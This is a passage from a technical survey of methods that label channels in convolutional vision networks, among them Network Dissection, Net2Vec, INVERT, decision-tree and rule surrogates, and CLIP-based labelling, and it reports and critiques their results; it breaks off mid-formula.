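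In 2017, Bau and colleagues found that changing the 0.04 cut-off altered the number of labelled channels but not the ranking of the networks. They didn't report the same check for the activation threshold.

### Labels by layer and by network

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the same work, checked the labels against human judgement. Workers first described the channels of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and the researchers kept those whose descriptions other workers confirmed. They then showed workers 15 image patches per channel with either the human description or the automatic label, and asked whether that text fitted most of the patches.

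| Layer | Channels people could name | Colour or texture | Object, part or scene | Automatic label accepted | Human label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 26 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 137 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 158 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 151 | 71% | 91% |

The remaining channels in each row had names of materials. Early layers mostly detect colours and textures, and later layers objects. The automatic labels are better in later layers, though even in layer 5 workers rejected 29 per cent of them. The percentages cover only channels that people could name, and the workers saw only the strongest responses. Some disagreements are about how to describe the same pattern. For one channel, a person wrote "horizontal lines" and the algorithm chose "crosswalk".

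In 2020, Bau and colleagues counted the concepts that channels matched in a VGG-16 trained on scenes. The 512 channels of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Channels two layers earlier matched 28 objects, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. Wan and colleagues note that research on the layers before the classifier still concentrates on the top ones, where nameable concepts are more likely to appear.

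When Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several designs, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But VGG had the most relative to its number of channels, so ResNet's lead is partly due to having more channels. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, probably because a scene contains many objects. The training task also affected which concepts the channels detected. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it had never received colour as input.

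Widening the last layer of an AlexNet from 256 to 768 channels produced many more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few. Batch normalisation raised accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but clearly reduced the number of unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets training rotate the channels into mixtures of one another more easily.

### Are single channels special directions?

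Labelling channels one at a time makes sense only if they are better candidates than arbitrary mixtures of channels. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had reported that random mixtures looked just as meaningful. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes:

r = Q f(x)

Here f(x) holds the values of the 256 channels at a position, and Q is a random rotation. Each new channel mixes all 256 old ones, with typical weights of about 1/16, just as rotating two concepts by 45 degrees mixes them in Shi and colleagues' example.

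A rotation loses no information, because the layers above can undo it by multiplying by the transpose of Q. But the fully rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. They also retrained the layers above, and accuracy reached 51.7 per cent with rotated channels and 51.9 per cent with unrotated ones. A network can therefore classify about as well when its channels detect far fewer recognisable concepts.

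The experiment shows that single channels are much better than random directions. It doesn't show that they are the best directions available. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, searched for better ones without using concept annotations, and then labelled the results with Network Dissection. These are their figures for 512 directions in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes:

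| Directions | Labelled | Different concepts | Precision | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channels | 414 | 204 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Learned directions | 407 | 269 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Principal components | 180 | 63 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

A direction's precision is the share of the image patches it marks that contain its concept. Principal components are the directions along which the channel values vary most. The learned directions cover about a third more concepts than the channels and have higher precision. The count of 414 labelled channels is also less informative than it seems, because 269 of the labels name scenes. A scene mask covers the whole image, so the label "bedroom" doesn't show whether the channel responds to beds, curtains or something else.

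### Net2Vec: one concept, several channels

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, started from the concept and asked how many channels are needed to find it. For each of 682 outlined concepts in Broden, they learned one weight per channel and predicted the concept's mask as

M(x; w) = σ(Σ_k w_k · [A_k(x) > T_k])

The bracket is 1 where channel k exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A pixel counts as part of the concept if this value is above 1/2, which happens when the weighted sum is positive. For "dog", a muzzle channel might have a weight of 1.5, a fur channel 0.8 and a grass channel −1.0. A pixel where only the fur and grass channels are active gets a sum of −0.2 and doesn't count as dog, while one where only the muzzle and fur channels are active gets 2.3 and does.

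Fong and Vedaldi tested the weights on images held back from training. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 76 per cent of concepts at outlining the concept, and for 88 per cent at deciding whether an image contained it. Most of the concepts for which a single channel did better were tiny objects or had few training examples. On average, combinations scored two to four times as high as single channels in networks trained with class labels, and five to six times as high in networks trained without them. Outlining worked best with the 8 most heavily weighted channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

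A weighted sum should have some advantage because it has more freedom than a single channel, and a good sum does not prove that the network itself combines the channels in this way. Another of their results is stronger evidence against single-channel labels. When they computed the IoU for each image separately, the best channel for "dog" scored zero on many photographs of dogs, often because none of its values passed the threshold. Network Dissection hides these failures because it adds up pixels over all images before dividing.

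A channel can also respond to several concepts. One channel in the same layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so "animal torso" would be a reasonable name for it. Labelling it from a fixed list would mean choosing one of the three animals, or "torso", which is too broad.

### Formulas as labels

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, addressed this problem by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, one channel in the last convolutional layer of their ResNet-18 matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Suppose such a channel is active on 10 pixels, of which 8 show non-blue water, 1 shows blue water and 1 shows something else. If water covers 24 pixels, half of them blue, then "water" has an IoU of 9/25 = 0.36 and "water AND NOT blue" has an IoU of 8/14 = 0.57.

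There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. It scores all single concepts, keeps the ten best, extends each by one more concept in every permitted way, keeps the ten best again, and repeats. This method is equivalent to Network Dissection when formulas are limited to one concept. Allowing up to ten concepts raised the mean IoU over 512 channels from 0.059 to 0.099. The score could hardly have fallen, since the search can always keep the shorter formula, but some labels changed in informative ways. Network Dissection had labelled one channel "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula listed pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, excluded football fields, and had an IoU of 0.17.

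Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 channels and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69 per cent responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31 per cent were polysemantic. The formula alone is not enough to distinguish the two. The images showed that one channel responded to vertical rails, which Broden does not label, although its formula, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", looks like a list of unrelated things. For 28 of the 88 meaningful channels, the images shared a visual pattern that the words in the formula did not reveal.

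Later researchers changed which activations the formula describes and how the search works. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) objected that the formulas covered only the highest activations, so they cluster a channel's activations into several ranges and look for a formula for each. In the car example, the values over 6 would still match "wheel", and the values between 2.5 and 6 would match "car AND NOT wheel" with an IoU of 7/11 = 0.64, higher than the 8/14 = 0.57 for "car".

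Beam search can also miss the best formula, because a concept that scores poorly alone may score well in combination with others. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) breaks the IoU into parts that let the search rule out formulas that cannot have the highest score, so it is guaranteed to find the one that does. That formula is the best only for the given threshold, images and list of concepts, and a poor choice of any of these would still give a poor label.

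### INVERT: ranking images instead of matching masks

Outlining concepts by hand takes a lot of work. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) proposed INVERT, which needs only a record of which images contain which concepts. It averages each feature map to a single number and labels the channel with the concept, or formula of concepts, that has the highest AUC. INVERT also needs no activation threshold, because AUC uses every image's value.

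AUC alone favours narrow labels, because a channel usually separates one particular class better than a broad group. INVERT can therefore require the label to cover a minimum share of the images. For one channel of a ResNet-18, the label "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covered 0.3 per cent of the images with an AUC of 0.96. A broader formula about trucks covered 0.7 per cent with an AUC of 0.92, and one about motor vehicles and public transport covered 1.6 per cent with an AUC of 0.82. The user has to choose between precision and breadth, much as the threshold in Network Dissection determined whether a channel was labelled "wheel" or "car".

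Bykov and colleagues compared the two methods on output units, whose correct labels are the classes they were trained on. INVERT identified 73.2 per cent of the classes for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and 86.9 per cent for a DenseNet-161, while Network Dissection identified 19.2 and 19.1 per cent. But Network Dissection compares locations with a mask, and a classifier's output unit gives only one number per image. The masks were also only rectangles around the objects. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs are maps, the methods were nearly equal. INVERT identified 98.8 per cent of the classes on one and Network Dissection 95.1 per cent, and both identified 95.2 per cent on the other. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer INVERT for channels that have feature maps.

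Ignoring location also has a drawback. If boats in the probe dataset nearly always appear on water, INVERT may give the same label to a channel for boats and a channel for the water around them, whereas masks would separate them.

INVERT also tests whether a channel's values differ between images with and without the concept by more than chance would explain. This rules out some bad labels, but a method that picks the best of so many candidates needs a stricter test. ImageNet and its broader categories supply 1,473 concepts, and about 74 of them would be expected to pass at the usual 5 per cent level even if the channel were unrelated to all of them.

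### Missing concepts and low scores

With either kind of measure, a channel can be labelled only with concepts that appear in the annotations. Bykov and colleagues demonstrated this with a ResNet-18 channel that INVERT had labelled "African chameleon". When they added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to the probe dataset, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The chameleon label had passed the significance test, and there was no sign in its score that a better concept was missing. The researchers found the better concept only because they already knew that ImageNet networks respond to such watermarks.

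A channel can also get a low score and no label because its concept is missing from the list, as Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017. But the score can be low even when the concept is on the list. A channel that was active only on dogs, but covered just 3 per cent of the dog pixels, would have an IoU of 0.03 and fall below the cut-off. In the VGG-16 that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020, the channel labelled "airplane" had an IoU of just 0.09. Yet a threshold on its highest value separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

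Doumanoglou and colleagues found the same mismatch on a larger scale in EfficientNet, a network trained on ImageNet. Their 1,280 learned directions had a mean IoU of 0.03, below the cut-off, but a mean precision of 0.74. The principal components had a slightly higher mean IoU, 0.04, but a mean precision of only 0.28. The image regions that most activated a learned direction were also closer together in CLIP's embedding space than those for a principal component, suggesting they had more in common. These averages show that ranking directions by IoU can put the more mixed ones first, but they don't prove that any particular direction below 0.04 has a single meaning.

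## Decision trees and rules built on channels

An overlap score measures how well a channel matches a concept, but not how the network uses the channel. To explain that use, some researchers fit a surrogate model, a simpler model such as a decision tree, to reproduce the network's predictions. If the surrogate refers to named channels, a person can read a prediction in terms of concepts such as heads and tails, or beds and stoves. This explanation can be wrong if the surrogate computes something different from the network or if the channels are misnamed. Fidelity, the agreement between surrogate and network, is fairly easy to measure, but it usually does not test the names.

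### One prediction as a weighted sum

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, started from networks trained with the filter loss, so each filter in the top convolutional layer tends to have a single peak. Above this layer are fully connected layers, in which every unit takes in all the values of the layer below. These layers only multiply, add and set negative totals to zero. On any one image, each unit either stays at zero or passes its total on unchanged, so the whole calculation reduces to a weighted sum:

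y = Σ_{h,w,d} g(h, w, d) · x(h, w, d) + b

Here y is the class's score before softmax, and x(h, w, d) is the value of channel d at row h and column w. The weight g(h, w, d) is the gradient, the rate at which y changes with x(h, w, d). Multiplying g(h, w, d) by x(h, w, d) gives that value's contribution to the score.

The weights differ between images because different units are at zero in each image. Suppose y = max(p − q, 0) + q, where p comes from a head filter and q from a wing filter. If p is 3 and q is 1, y is 3, and the weights are 1 for p and 0 for q. If p is 1 and q is 3, y is still 3, but the weights are 0 for p and 1 for q. Zhang and colleagues expect something similar in real networks, which may recognise a standing bird by its head and a flying bird by its wings.

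They then reduce each feature map of L × L positions to a single number:

x_d = (1/s_d) Σ_{h,w} x(h, w, d), g_d = (s_d/L²) Σ_{h,w} g(h, w, d)

The constant s_d, the channel's average value over all images and positions, puts the channels on a common scale. The score is then approximately Σ_d g_d x_d + b. This is exact if a channel's weight is the same at every position, as it is in a network with global average pooling and one linear layer. Fully connected layers have a separate weight for each position, so the approximation can give a peak too much or too little credit. Zhang and colleagues justify the approximation on the grounds that each filter has a single peak, but that does not make the weights equal. Finally, they divide each image's weights, score and constant b by the length of the weight vector, so that the weights have length 1.

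### From one leaf per image to shared modes

The tree begins with a root and one leaf for every training image of the class. Each leaf holds that image's own weights. The algorithm then repeatedly picks two nodes directly below the root and puts a new node above them. The new node is a "decision mode", one weighted sum that has to serve for all the images beneath it:

h(x) = Σ_d α_d ḡ_d x_d + b

The vector ḡ is the direction most similar to the images' own weights, which is simply their sum scaled to length 1. Each α_d is 1 if the mode keeps channel d and 0 if it drops it. The algorithm chooses α and b to minimise

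(1/n) Σ_i (h(x_i) − y_i)² + λ Σ_d α_d

so the mode has to predict the scores of its n images with few channels.

Suppose two images have the weights (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). Their sum is (1.4, 0.6, 0.8), or (0.81, 0.35, 0.46) after scaling. If the mode drops the second channel, its weights are (0.81, 0, 0.46). The mode captures both images' heavy reliance on the first channel. For the first image, however, it omits the second channel, which mattered, and includes the third, which did not.

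To decide which nodes to merge, the algorithm tries to raise

log E = Σ_i log P(x_i) − Σ_i log Q(x_i) − β|V|

The sums run over the images of the class. P(x_i) is high if the current tree gives image i a high score compared with all training images, including those of other classes, and Q(x_i) is the same quantity for the starting tree. |V| is the number of nodes directly below the root. Zhang and colleagues set β to 1, so the net gain of a merge is 1 minus the amount by which it lowers the first sum. At each step the algorithm merges the pair with the largest net gain per image. It never undoes a merge, and it stops when no merge has a positive net gain. For VGG-16 on the 30 categories of ILSVRC Animal-Part, the finished trees had an average of 4.8 modes directly below the root and 69 nodes in the tenth layer.

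At each node, this tree sends an image to the child whose weights are most similar to the image's own, whereas an ordinary decision tree applies a test to the image. Finding the image's weights requires running the network and computing its gradients, so the tree can summarise the network's predictions but can't replace the network.

### Where the part names come from

No part names have entered the procedure so far. Once the tree is finished, a table A assigns each filter to one part, with A_md = 1 if filter d belongs to part m and 0 otherwise. The contribution of part m is then the sum over its filters:

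c_m = Σ_d A_md w_d x_d

where w_d is the mode's weight for filter d. For ILSVRC Animal-Part, the researchers filled in the table by hand after looking at the image regions that activated each filter. For Pascal VOC and the CUB-2011 birds, they gave each filter the name of the nearest annotated landmark. On the birds the choice was between breast, forehead, nape and tail, so even a filter for feet would have received one of these four names.

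Suppose a mode has the weights (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and an image has the activations (3, 1.5, 3). The three filters contribute 2, 1 and 1. If filters 1 and 2 are named "head" and filter 3 is named "tail", the head accounts for 3 of 4, or 75 per cent. If filter 2 is renamed "tail", the head's share falls to 50 per cent. The names do not affect the image's score, its path through the tree, or how closely the tree matches the network. Measuring that match therefore cannot establish which names are right.

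### How closely the tree matches the network

Zhang and colleagues evaluated each layer of the tree separately. These are their averages for VGG-16 on ILSVRC Animal-Part:

| Nodes used | Accuracy | Error in score | Fit of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network itself | 96.7% | – | – |
| Second layer | 94.4% | 0.052 | 0.23 |
| Tenth layer | 88.7% | 0.063 | 0.36 |
| Hundredth layer | 88.7% | 0.034 | 0.65 |
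| Leaves | 87.8% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The second layer consists of the nodes directly below the root. Zhang and colleagues report the error in score as a fraction of the range of scores. To measure the fit, they compare each filter's contribution under the tree with its contribution under the image's own weights, and divide the smaller by the larger. A contribution with the wrong sign counts as zero.

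The second layer loses only 2.3 points of accuracy, but its fit is just 0.23. Wrong contributions can still add up to the right total. If the true contributions are 2, 1 and 1 and the tree gives 1, 0 and 3, both add up to 4, but the ratios are 1/2, 0 and 1/3, for an average fit of 0.28. Part of the mismatch is deliberate, since a mode leaves out some filters to stay short, and those filters score zero. Still, the upper modes, which Zhang and colleagues most want people to read, are a poor guide to which filters the network used on a particular image.

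The perfect fit and zero score error at the leaves are trivial, because a leaf keeps every filter and uses the image's own weights, so identical values are compared. The leaves have the lowest accuracy because the algorithm builds them only from images of the class and does not train them to reject anything else.

Accuracy also differs from agreement with the network. For VGG-M on the birds, the second layer was right on 97.2 per cent of the images and the network on 96.0 per cent, so the two must have disagreed on at least 1.2 per cent.

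In a further test, the researchers measured each part's causal role directly by removing the activations of all filters assigned to it and recording how far the network's score fell. They then compared this fall with the part's contribution according to the tree. On CUB-2011, the errors at the tree's second layer, as a share of the average score, were 2.8 per cent for the breast, 0.4 for the forehead, 1.3 for the nape and 0.5 for the tail. The average error was 1.3 per cent at this layer and 0.9 per cent at the hundredth.

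These errors are small even though the fit for single filters on the same birds was only 0.21. When many filters are added up, their errors can cancel. The published formula also averages signed differences, so an overestimate on one image can offset an underestimate on another. An error of 0.5 per cent matters much more if the tail contributes 1 per cent of the score than if it contributes 20 per cent.

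The removal test cannot check the names either. In the example with three filters, a person who calls filters 1 and 2 "head" expects removing them to lower the score by 3, and a person who calls only filter 1 "head" expects removing it to lower the score by 2. If the weighted sum is accurate, both will be right, because the test measures how a set of filters affects the score, whatever the set is called. Zhang and colleagues describe the tree as approximate and accept that some filters may respond to unrelated things in difficult images.

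### Trees over concepts read from a layer

Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, attached concept names before building the tree. Their method works on networks trained in the ordinary way. They ran the annotated Broden images through a ResNet-50 and, for each concept, trained a linear classifier to tell from one layer's activations whether an image contained it. About 200 concepts had enough examples, and they kept the classifiers that were at least 75 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Colours such as black and grey were the easiest to detect.

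They then gave the network a new last layer that sorted photographs into flowers, dogs, cars and people. They recorded which concepts the classifiers detected in each photograph, and fitted a decision tree to the network's predictions. A tree with at most five questions on any path, and so at most 32 leaves, agreed with the network on 91.3 per cent of the photographs. This tree predicts "car" if a wheel is detected, and "person" if an eyebrow is detected but no wheel is.

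Each name in this tree refers to a combination of channels, much as in Net2Vec. The classifiers show that the layer contains information about wheels, but not that the network uses it. A less accurate classifier may even increase the tree's fidelity. If the "wheel" classifier responded to every car, including cars whose wheels are out of view, it would be worse at detecting wheels, but the tree would agree with the network more often. Chyung and colleagues tested the classifiers on Broden images, but the new photographs had no concept labels to reveal such a mistake.

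*Towards Automated Concept-based Decision Tree Explanations for CNNs* (Elshawi, Sherif and Sakr, 2021) builds a separate tree for each image it explains. Its method, ACDTE, finds the 100 most similar images in another collection, cuts them into segments with a segmentation network, and clusters the segments by their activations. Each cluster counts as a concept, which a classifier learns to detect. A tree over the detected concepts then learns to imitate the CNN on the 100 images. For a photograph that a ResNet-50 classified as a coast, the tree's path was "mountain" and "sea". The tree also gives counterfactuals, which are changes that would lead to a different prediction. With "mountain" and "tree" but no "sea", it would predict "snowy mountain".

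At a depth of ten, the trees had a fidelity of 0.87 on their training images, measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. This figure may partly reflect memorisation, because a tree that deep can have up to 1,024 leaves and each was trained on only 100 images. The image to be explained is a better test, as it comes from a different collection. On 1,000 such images, the tree's answer matched the network's 91 per cent of the time.

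Elshawi and colleagues also asked 30 people to judge the concepts. When shown a cluster of segments and a random set, 87 per cent picked the cluster as more meaningful. Given an image, the network's prediction and four concepts, 85 per cent chose the method's top concept as the one that contributed most. But the participants saw only the pictures and the prediction, and people would probably choose a picture of buildings to explain "street" whether or not the network relied on buildings. Their choices show that people find the explanation plausible, but don't establish that it describes what the network uses.

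### Rules over channels that are on or off

Other surrogates treat each channel as either on or off. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) adds up the values in a channel's feature map and counts the channel as on if the total exceeds the channel's average total over the training images. It then fits a decision tree to these on/off values and turns each path from root to leaf into a rule. A rule can also require a channel to be off, which the part-based explanations of Zhang's group could not express.

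Townsend and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks from scratch to distinguish three kinds of road scene, using all ten combinations of five scenes. The rules below use the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer:

| Scenes | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 |
| Desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 |
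| Driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 |
| Average of all ten combinations | 87.9% | 78.3% | 33 |

Much of the lost accuracy probably comes from the switches. If a channel's average total is 10, totals of 11 and 50 both count as on, although the network may treat them very differently. The nearly equal accuracies in the second row do not prove that the rules imitate the network well. The rules and the network are each wrong on about 18.5 per cent of the images, so if they were wrong on different images, they would disagree on about 37 per cent of all images.

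The researchers named the channels by hand, using the ten training images that activated each one most. With these names, one rule for the first combination is "crowd and no grass means street". This rule works for a network that has only distinguished streets from forest and desert roads, though it would be a poor rule for a person. It also explains why the network, like the rules, misclassified a forest road with people and no grass as a street.

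Some names were little more than guesses. Townsend and colleagues called one channel "grey" because several of its images had large grey areas, and gave another the placeholder "TreesMisc" because they could find no clear common feature. As they point out, neither name affects the rules' accuracy. They argue that the channels support rules that approximate the network, whatever the channels are called. Their evidence supports the claim that these channels carry information about the scene, but it does not show whether "crowd" is the right name for any of them.

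They also extracted rules that connect one layer's channels to those of the next. Each additional layer lowered the accuracy, and the number of conditions grew exponentially.

### Automatic names for the rules

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) automated the naming of channels and replaced the tree with the rule learner FOLD-SE-M, which learns a general rule and then its exceptions, as in "birds fly, unless they are penguins". For example, a rule might label a room a bathroom if the bathtub channel is on and the bed channel is off, unless a listed exception applies. The rules replace all the layers after the last convolution.

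To name a channel, the method takes the images that activate it most and keeps only the regions where it is active. It then uses the annotated object outlines of the ADE20K collection to compute, for each concept,

score = active pixels on the concept / active pixels

Padalkar and colleagues call this an IoU, but the denominator leaves out the parts of the concept where the channel is inactive. A channel active on only four pixels of a 40-pixel wall would score 1, while its true IoU would be 0.1. Unlike Network Dissection's IoU, this score doesn't penalise channels that respond to a small part of an object, but it favours large things such as walls, which many active regions will overlap by chance.

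The method adds up the scores over the chosen images and scales them to a total of 1. The label includes every concept whose score is within a set margin of the highest. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the label "cabinets, door". A combined label is more accurate than a single word for a channel that responds to several things. It still describes only the strongest responses, whereas in the rules the channel also counts as on for many weaker ones.

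Padalkar and colleagues found their rules more accurate than ERIC's on all the datasets they compared, with fewer conditions. Their rules also matched the network more closely wherever ERIC's fidelity was known. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they took ERIC's figures from earlier papers and their own VGG-16 had been pretrained on ImageNet, unlike the networks in ERIC's road-scene experiments. Fidelity generally fell as the number of classes rose, which they attribute to the information lost in the switches. All versions did poorly with ten kinds of room, where the network itself reached only 70 per cent.

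One way to get shorter rules is to train the network for them. In *Elite BackProp* (2021), Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi added a loss that ties each class to a few "elite" filters. It reinforces the filters most likely to be active for a class and penalises the rest, so that each filter is active rarely but strongly. They report no loss of accuracy. Padalkar and colleagues used it with five elite filters per class on the smaller datasets and 20 on the larger ones, and got much smaller rule sets without losing accuracy or fidelity. Like the class-specific gates, though, the loss assigns filters to classes rather than to visible features, so the filters' names still have to come from ADE20K.

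Later work on these rules continued to change the channels. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) groups channels with similar feature maps before extracting rules. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that rule sets are often less accurate than the network they replace. *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) extends rule extraction to vision transformers.

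### Rules that depend on the name

In most of these methods, shuffling the channel labels would not change any prediction. *POEM* (Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava, 2022) is a partial exception. It labels the channels of the last convolutional layer with Network Dissection, using a segmentation network to outline the concepts. It then records a concept for an image only if the concept is in the image, a channel with that label is highly active, and at least half of the highly active area lies on the concept. If a channel for windows had the label "bed", it would rarely meet the last condition, and POEM would seldom record a bed. POEM discards any concept that it records in fewer than 1 per cent of the images.

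A wrong label can therefore make a rule disappear, which cannot happen in ERIC. But the check is not independent, because the same segmentation network supplies both the labels and the outlines. If it mislabels sofas as beds, the error will appear in both.

Dadvar and colleagues applied POEM to a ResNet-18 that distinguished bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms with 92.4 per cent accuracy. The rule "if bed, then bedroom" applied to 19 per cent of the images, and the network predicted a bedroom for 99 per cent of these. Since a third of the images show bedrooms, the rule accounts for a little over half of the bedroom images. A rule that linked tiles to kitchens held for 86 per cent of the images with tiles. POEM offers three algorithms for finding rules, and users control the number of rules by setting the smallest share of images that a rule may cover. People are meant to read the rules one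 at a time, so no single figure measures how well they jointly reproduce the network.

Dadvar and colleagues conclude that the network is probably using the beds. Their evidence shows that a channel responds to beds and that the network usually predicts "bedroom" when that channel is active. Both could be true even if the channel had no effect on the prediction. The channel's weights to the three classes would show whether it has one.

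### Splits that combine many values

Even a very good surrogate may not base its decisions on single channels. Hada and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small "oblique" tree can replace the fully connected layers of a network. At each node, the tree computes a weighted sum of many activations and sends the image left or right depending on whether the sum is positive. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán developed the method further in 2025 in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*.

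Standard algorithms build a tree from the top, one split at a time, and never revise a split. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán instead start with a complete tree and repeatedly adjust each node while holding the others fixed. For a node that splits the images, the task is to send each one to the child that leads to the network's answer. The objective for node i is

E_i = (errors on the images that reach node i) + λ n_i^α Σ_k |w_ik|

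where n_i is the number of images that reach the node and w_ik are its weights. The penalty drives most weights to zero, and α determines whether the nodes near the root or those near the leaves end up with fewer weights.

They tested the method on LeNet-5, a small network, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The last convolutional layer has 16 channels of 5 × 5 values, and the tree treats all 400 values as separate inputs. The best tree had 12 leaves and 1,298 non-zero weights, compared with 59,134 parameters in the layers it replaced. It got 11.7 per cent of the test images wrong, about one percentage point more than the network. Of two trees that used a single value at each split, the better one had 4,400 nodes and got 21.8 per cent wrong. In this network, then, the evidence for a class is spread over many values.

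The small tree is still hard to describe in words. Its first split uses 122 values and the split between coats and shirts uses 193, and Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán do not name any of them. They map the image regions that a node's values depend on, which shows where in the image a node's input comes from but not what pattern it responds to. The node that separates bags from sneakers uses only 32 values, with the largest positive weights in the top left of the image, where a bag has a corner and a shoe leaves empty space.

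They checked this account on an oddly shaped bag that both the network and the tree had classified as a shoe. When they drew in the missing corner, both classified it correctly. They also used the weights of several nodes to choose which activations to keep in the original network, and set the others to zero. The network could then recognise only certain classes. Both experiments tested the network itself, although the first used a single image. The results support claims about regions and groups of values, but not a name for any one channel.

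## Labelling channels with image-text models

Network Dissection and INVERT can only give a channel a name already attached to the probe images, and labelling images is slow. For ImageNet, more than 25,000 workers annotated 14 million images, according to OpenAI's introduction to its CLIP model. CLIP instead learned from captions already on the internet, and it can score how well almost any phrase fits an image. Researchers have since used it and similar models to label channels without needing outlines or lists of what each image contains.

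### One space for images and phrases

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same for both networks. Training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its own caption, and lowers the similarity between that image's embedding and those of the other captions in the batch.

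Suppose embeddings had only two values, and a photograph of a kettle had the embedding (0.28, 0.96). If the embedding of "a kettle" is (0, 1) and that of "a lorry" is (1, 0), the photograph's similarities to them are 0.96 and 0.28, so "a kettle" fits better. The same comparison works for any phrase, including one that never appeared as a category in training. Adding a concept to the possible labels therefore takes one run of the text network, whereas Network Dissection would need new outlines of the concept on many images.

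CLIP's embedding describes a whole image, so in a photo of a kettle on a stove, the embedding by itself doesn't show whether a channel was active on the kettle or on the stove.

### MILAN: describing the strongest regions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann et al., 2022) introduces MILAN, which keeps the location of a channel's activations but does not use CLIP. MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a channel most and marks the regions where the channel exceeds the 99th percentile of its values. A captioning model then describes what the regions have in common.

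Ordinary captions describe one whole image, so the researchers had to collect their own training data. They showed people the marked regions for about 20,000 units from seven networks, with three people per unit, and asked what the regions shared. The captioning model learned to predict these descriptions, and a second model learned how common each description is overall. MILAN chooses the description d with the highest value of

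log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where E is the set of marked regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe them as d, and p(d) is the probability of d for any unit. The second term favours descriptions that people rarely use, and λ is 0.2.

One unit in a scene network responded to grass near animals, but not to grass alone. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.02 for the unit's regions and 0.01 overall, while "grass near animals" has 0.015 for those regions and 0.0001 overall. With λ = 0.2, "animals" scores −3.91 + 0.92 = −2.99 and "grass near animals" scores −4.20 + 1.84 = −2.36, so the method chooses the more specific description despite its lower probability. With λ = 1, the method tended to produce broken English, because common words such as "the" lowered the score too much.

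When applied to a new network, MILAN described brass instruments as noodle dishes. Other descriptions were vague, such as "similar color patterns", or described the surroundings of the marked region. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy* that MILAN's need for a specially collected dataset limits its use on other tasks.

### CLIP-Dissect: matching words to activations

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels channels without new training data. It first computes the CLIP similarity between every probe image and every word on a list, by default the 20,000 most common English words. It then runs the same images through the network under study and averages each feature map to one number. Finally, it gives each channel the word whose similarities best match the channel's activations across the images.

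A plain cosine similarity between the two sets of numbers worked badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the channel. Oikarinen and Weng obtained their best results with a score they call SoftWPMI:

score(t) = Σ_x log[1 + m(x)(p(t|x) − 1)] − log p(t)

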